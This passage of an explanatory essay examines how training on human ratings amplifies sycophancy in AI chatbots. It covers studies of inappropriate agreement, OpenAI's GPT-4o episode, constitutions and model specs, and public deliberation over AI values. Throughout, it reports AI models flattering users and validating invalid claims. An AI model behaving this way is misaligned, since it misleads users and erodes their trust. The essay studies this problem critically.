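Overall, the preference for validation was weak, and it was often strongest where the user deserved agreement. But Chatbot Arena's users strongly favoured validation of invalid moral claims, while the Community Alignment raters slightly disfavoured it. This fits the idea that flattery appeals most to the people being flattered, but it may not fully explain the difference, because the datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that wrote the replies.

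The result also depends on which moral claims the language model classed as invalid. Its labels matched the majority label from three of the paper's authors on 92% of 299 test items, and the researchers gave claims based on religion or personal values a separate label. But someone who disagreed with the authors about family duties might label some of the claims differently.

Training can turn a weak preference into a strong habit. Developers usually reward the model for high scores and penalise it for moving away from its original behaviour. If replies that agree with the user all score higher than the others by the same amount, then the best the model can do is

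new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(score gap / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing reply 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a score gap of 0.20. If the model originally agreed half the time and λ is 0.1, it will agree 88% of the time after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a correction that prevents training from making a model agree with users more often than before, while otherwise changing the result as little as possible.

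Inappropriate agreement with users also has causes other than ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a profile of the user before the user's question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A developer would therefore have to check for this effect even if its raters were perfectly impartial.

When a rater has a stake in the answer, the developer should find a different rater instead of giving up on raters. If a reply concerns a user's quarrel with her sister, the developer could ask people who aren't involved to rate it, and have some of them read it as the sister would. The user can still report whether the reply was clear or made her feel heard.

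### Consequences a rater can't foresee

A rater usually sees one conversation, but a chatbot may affect someone's life over months. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks, most of whom discussed personal matters with an assigned AI every other day. After each conversation, people with the sycophantic AI felt more understood than those with the neutral one, and found their AI more helpful. But they reported being less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (an average of 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, but if it is real, a rater scoring a single conversation could not have detected it.

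After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction may not be enough. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, people with the sycophantic AI felt increasingly understood by it over the weeks, so their ratings of the AI would not have shown the problem, which the researchers found by asking people about other parts of their lives.

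Some judgements are too hard even for specialists. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, discusses what could go wrong if AI systems do more of the research on making AI safe. It calls a research task crisp if experts reliably agree on the right answer, and fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to judge. People recognise a bus in a photograph even if they can't define exactly what makes it one, much as they recognised the better kidney patient in an easy pair.

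Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as combining evidence that a new AI system is safe, or deciding what tests of limited systems imply about much more capable ones. As an example of the first, suppose each of five tests would miss a dangerous system 20% of the time. All five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases if their failures are independent, but they may all miss it one time in five if they depend on the same false assumption. A reviewer with five reassuring reports may not be able to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

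On these tasks, training a model on people's approval removes only the mistakes they notice. Scientists often discover such mistakes eventually, as physicists did after believing for much of the nineteenth century that light travelled through a substance called the aether. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI developers may not discover theirs in time, because a mistaken safety assessment could lead them to release a dangerous system.

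They support this with reasoning and historical examples rather than an experiment, and they accept that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. Their argument gives no reason to replace ordinary raters with experts, since the flawed judgements they describe include those of researchers. Their two alternatives are to train models on similar tasks that people can check, hoping the skill carries over, or to divide a hard task into parts that people can check. They don't think either is ready. Existing methods of dividing tasks, including debate, lack a good way to combine pieces of evidence that may share a flaw.

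Raters face the same difficulty when a value question depends on a prediction. For example, whether chatbots should act as companions for lonely people depends partly on how years of use would affect those people's friendships. A rater can say how much she values comfort compared with independence, but she can only guess at those effects.

### Divided publics and the authority to decide

Suppose 52% of the public think a chatbot should help someone write a letter in favour of assisted dying, and 48% think it should refuse. A majority of 11 randomly chosen raters would side with the smaller group about 45% of the time. A much larger panel would identify the majority view more reliably, but the developer would still need a reason to let the majority overrule nearly half the population.

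That reason has to concern legitimacy, meaning whether the decision-maker had the right to decide, rather than accuracy. Coyne illustrates the difference with the 2020 US presidential election. Who won is a fact, but he thinks that whether a chatbot should say so or decline to discuss it is a question for democratic input. This is debatable, because a vote for silence would leave users less informed about a settled matter. Still, the two questions are different, and a historian's expertise would only help answer who won.

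Philosophers have suggested several sources of authority over other people, including consent, fairness and democratic representation. Coyne points out that a lone annotator has none of these. He thinks even a representative group probably gains authority only if the company agrees to be bound by its decisions. He compares this to a government setting up an independent agency that can then overrule it. However, a company that can dissolve its panel at any time has given up less power than a government bound by law.

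### Principles written by the developer

A developer can also train its system to follow a document that describes how it should behave. Anthropic published a new version of such a document, called a constitution, for its Claude models in January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), the company replaced the 2023 version partly because Claude had trouble applying its guidelines to situations they didn't cover.

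Anthropic wants its models to be:

- broadly safe, which includes not undermining people's ability to oversee AI;
- broadly ethical;
- compliant with Anthropic's more specific guidelines;
- genuinely helpful.

*Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* describes an 84-page document, written mainly for Claude, that explains the reasoning behind Claude's values and how to balance them. The document also sets a few absolute rules, such as a ban on helping with bioweapons.

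Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the constitution both to produce training text and to rank responses. Suppose a man asks for help hiding his gambling losses from his wife. A language model reads two possible replies alongside the relevant principles. One reply drafts a lie, and the other suggests how he might tell her about the losses. If the principles cover honesty and harm to third parties, the model should rank the second reply higher, regardless of which one the man prefers. Training then makes Claude more likely to write replies like it.

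OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revises from time to time. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes an August 2026 update that clarified how its assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and what kinds of relational interaction are appropriate with teenagers. The guidance on premises is directly relevant to sycophancy. If a woman asks how to punish her sister for deliberately ruining a wedding, a sycophantic reply would accept that the sister did it deliberately.

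Writing a principle down doesn't ensure that the system follows it. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the faulty GPT-4o update, but the company had no pre-release test for it.

Written criteria can encourage the behaviour they are meant to prevent. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that might lead an automated judge to favour sycophantic replies. They then trained a small language model using criteria that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Emphasising these values raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. The effect was modest, and values chosen at random shifted the rate in both directions. But a developer who tells an LLM judge to reward supportive replies should check whether it also rewards replies that endorse people's mistakes.

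### Principles chosen by the public

Collective Constitutional AI uses the same kind of training, but the developer recruits a group of outsiders to choose the principles. In Coyne's description, this group represents the public or has some other claim to legitimacy. A language model then applies the principles when ranking replies, so members of the group don't need to score replies and can spend their time on the principles.

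The developer still has a lot of influence, because it decides whom to invite, how to word the questions, which similar suggestions to merge, and what to do when two popular principles conflict. The model's interpretation of the principles also depends on what it learned from its training text. It might apply a ban on deception to a surprise party. To catch such problems, the developer could show participants pairs of replies that the model has ranked by their principles and ask whether the rankings match what they meant.

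Inverse Constitutional AI uses a language model to extract principles from ratings people have already given. Raters could then see which principles their choices had been training the system to follow. If the list included "Agree with the user", they might well object. But the extracted principles, like the reasons people give for their own choices, may sound plausible without being the real explanation.

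Citizens' deliberation is better suited to questions that few people have thought about, such as whether a chatbot should alert someone when a user describes a plan to harm himself. Randomly chosen members of the public hear from specialists, question them, discuss the issue and make a recommendation. On the chatbot question, they might hear from psychiatrists, bereaved families and privacy lawyers.

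This could improve both accuracy and legitimacy. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund's comparison of political representatives to juries, whose verdicts people have reason to accept both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random. Both reasons are weaker when the jury is small. If 60% of the public hold a view, a random jury of 15 will start with a majority against it about 21% of the time. Several juries would be a better guide, and if they reached different conclusions, the developer would learn that one jury's recommendation had depended partly on chance.

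Discussion may not produce agreement, as the New Zealand jury on assisted dying found. The developer should also say in advance whether it will be bound by the result. Otherwise it can adopt the recommendations it likes and describe them as the public's decision.

### Answers that present several views

If no principle would satisfy most people, the chatbot can describe the main positions and let the user choose. Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues show in *Nothing Comes Without Its World* how people who value fairness equally can still mean different things by it. Fairness can mean doing as much as possible for whoever is worst off, a view associated with the philosopher John Rawls, or treating like cases alike, a view associated with Aristotle.

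Suppose a father asks whether it is fair to leave more money to the poorer of his two daughters. The first view favours giving her more. The second favours equal shares unless the daughters differ in a relevant way, and he would have to decide whether need counts. A reply could explain both views and what each would mean for the family.

Raters can help with such replies without settling the dispute. Someone who believes in equal inheritance can judge whether the reply states her reasons fairly, and someone who disagrees can do the same for the other side.

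Somebody still has to choose which views to include. A reply that gives equal space to a well-supported claim and a baseless one misleads the user, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues count such false balance as a form of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues found that users may also read a neutral reply as approval. And training on users' choices will tend to reward flattery, because most of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants preferred a flattering AI to one that gave several perspectives.

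### Fewer people with more control

The main objection to withholding questions from raters is that it gives a few employees power that many raters used to share. Amanda Askell of Anthropic wrote most of *Claude's constitution*, her colleague Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts, and three others made significant contributions. Many more people at Anthropic and elsewhere also contributed, as did several Claude models, but none of them were elected.

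Defenders of written principles can reply that raters never had much of this power, because they follow instructions written by employees. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions for InstructGPT's raters and answered their questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. Even Anthropic, which gave its raters more freedom, discussed hard cases with them in an ongoing chat channel. Arzberger and colleagues call this problem the "tyranny of the crowd worker", in which authority over a system's values lies with annotators or whoever writes their guidelines, and neither group represents the public.

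A company loses little by withholding value questions from raters who apply detailed rules, since the rules already determine most of their judgements. It loses more when raters would have given their own opinions. A widow may mark down a condolence message that everyone at the company thought was kind. If the company stops asking people like her, it loses that correction, however carefully its staff write the principles.

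Employees do not always judge better than users. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI employees noticed something wrong, but other employees overruled them.

An advantage of written principles is that outsiders can read them and object, which is much harder when the policy is implicit in thousands of ratings. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says a core reason for having the Spec is the company's belief that control over AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of a few". Publishing the Spec helps people criticise the company's decisions, but it doesn't let them make any. Leaving decisions to the company seems acceptable for matters such as whether a chatbot sounds cheerful or formal, and Coyne argues that a company has a legitimate interest in the style of its own product. Leaving them to the company is much harder to justify when the question is what a chatbot should say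 about assisted dying.

More public control can make it less clear who is responsible. A company clearly has to answer for harm caused by a policy its employees set, but if raters or a citizens' panel set the policy, the company can say it was right not to interfere. Coyne warns that a company might claim to defer to other people's judgement while keeping most of the control, and so appear to share the blame for decisions it made itself. If Anthropic or OpenAI invites the public to suggest principles, then rewrites them and decides how much each should count, the company has made the decision and should answer for it.
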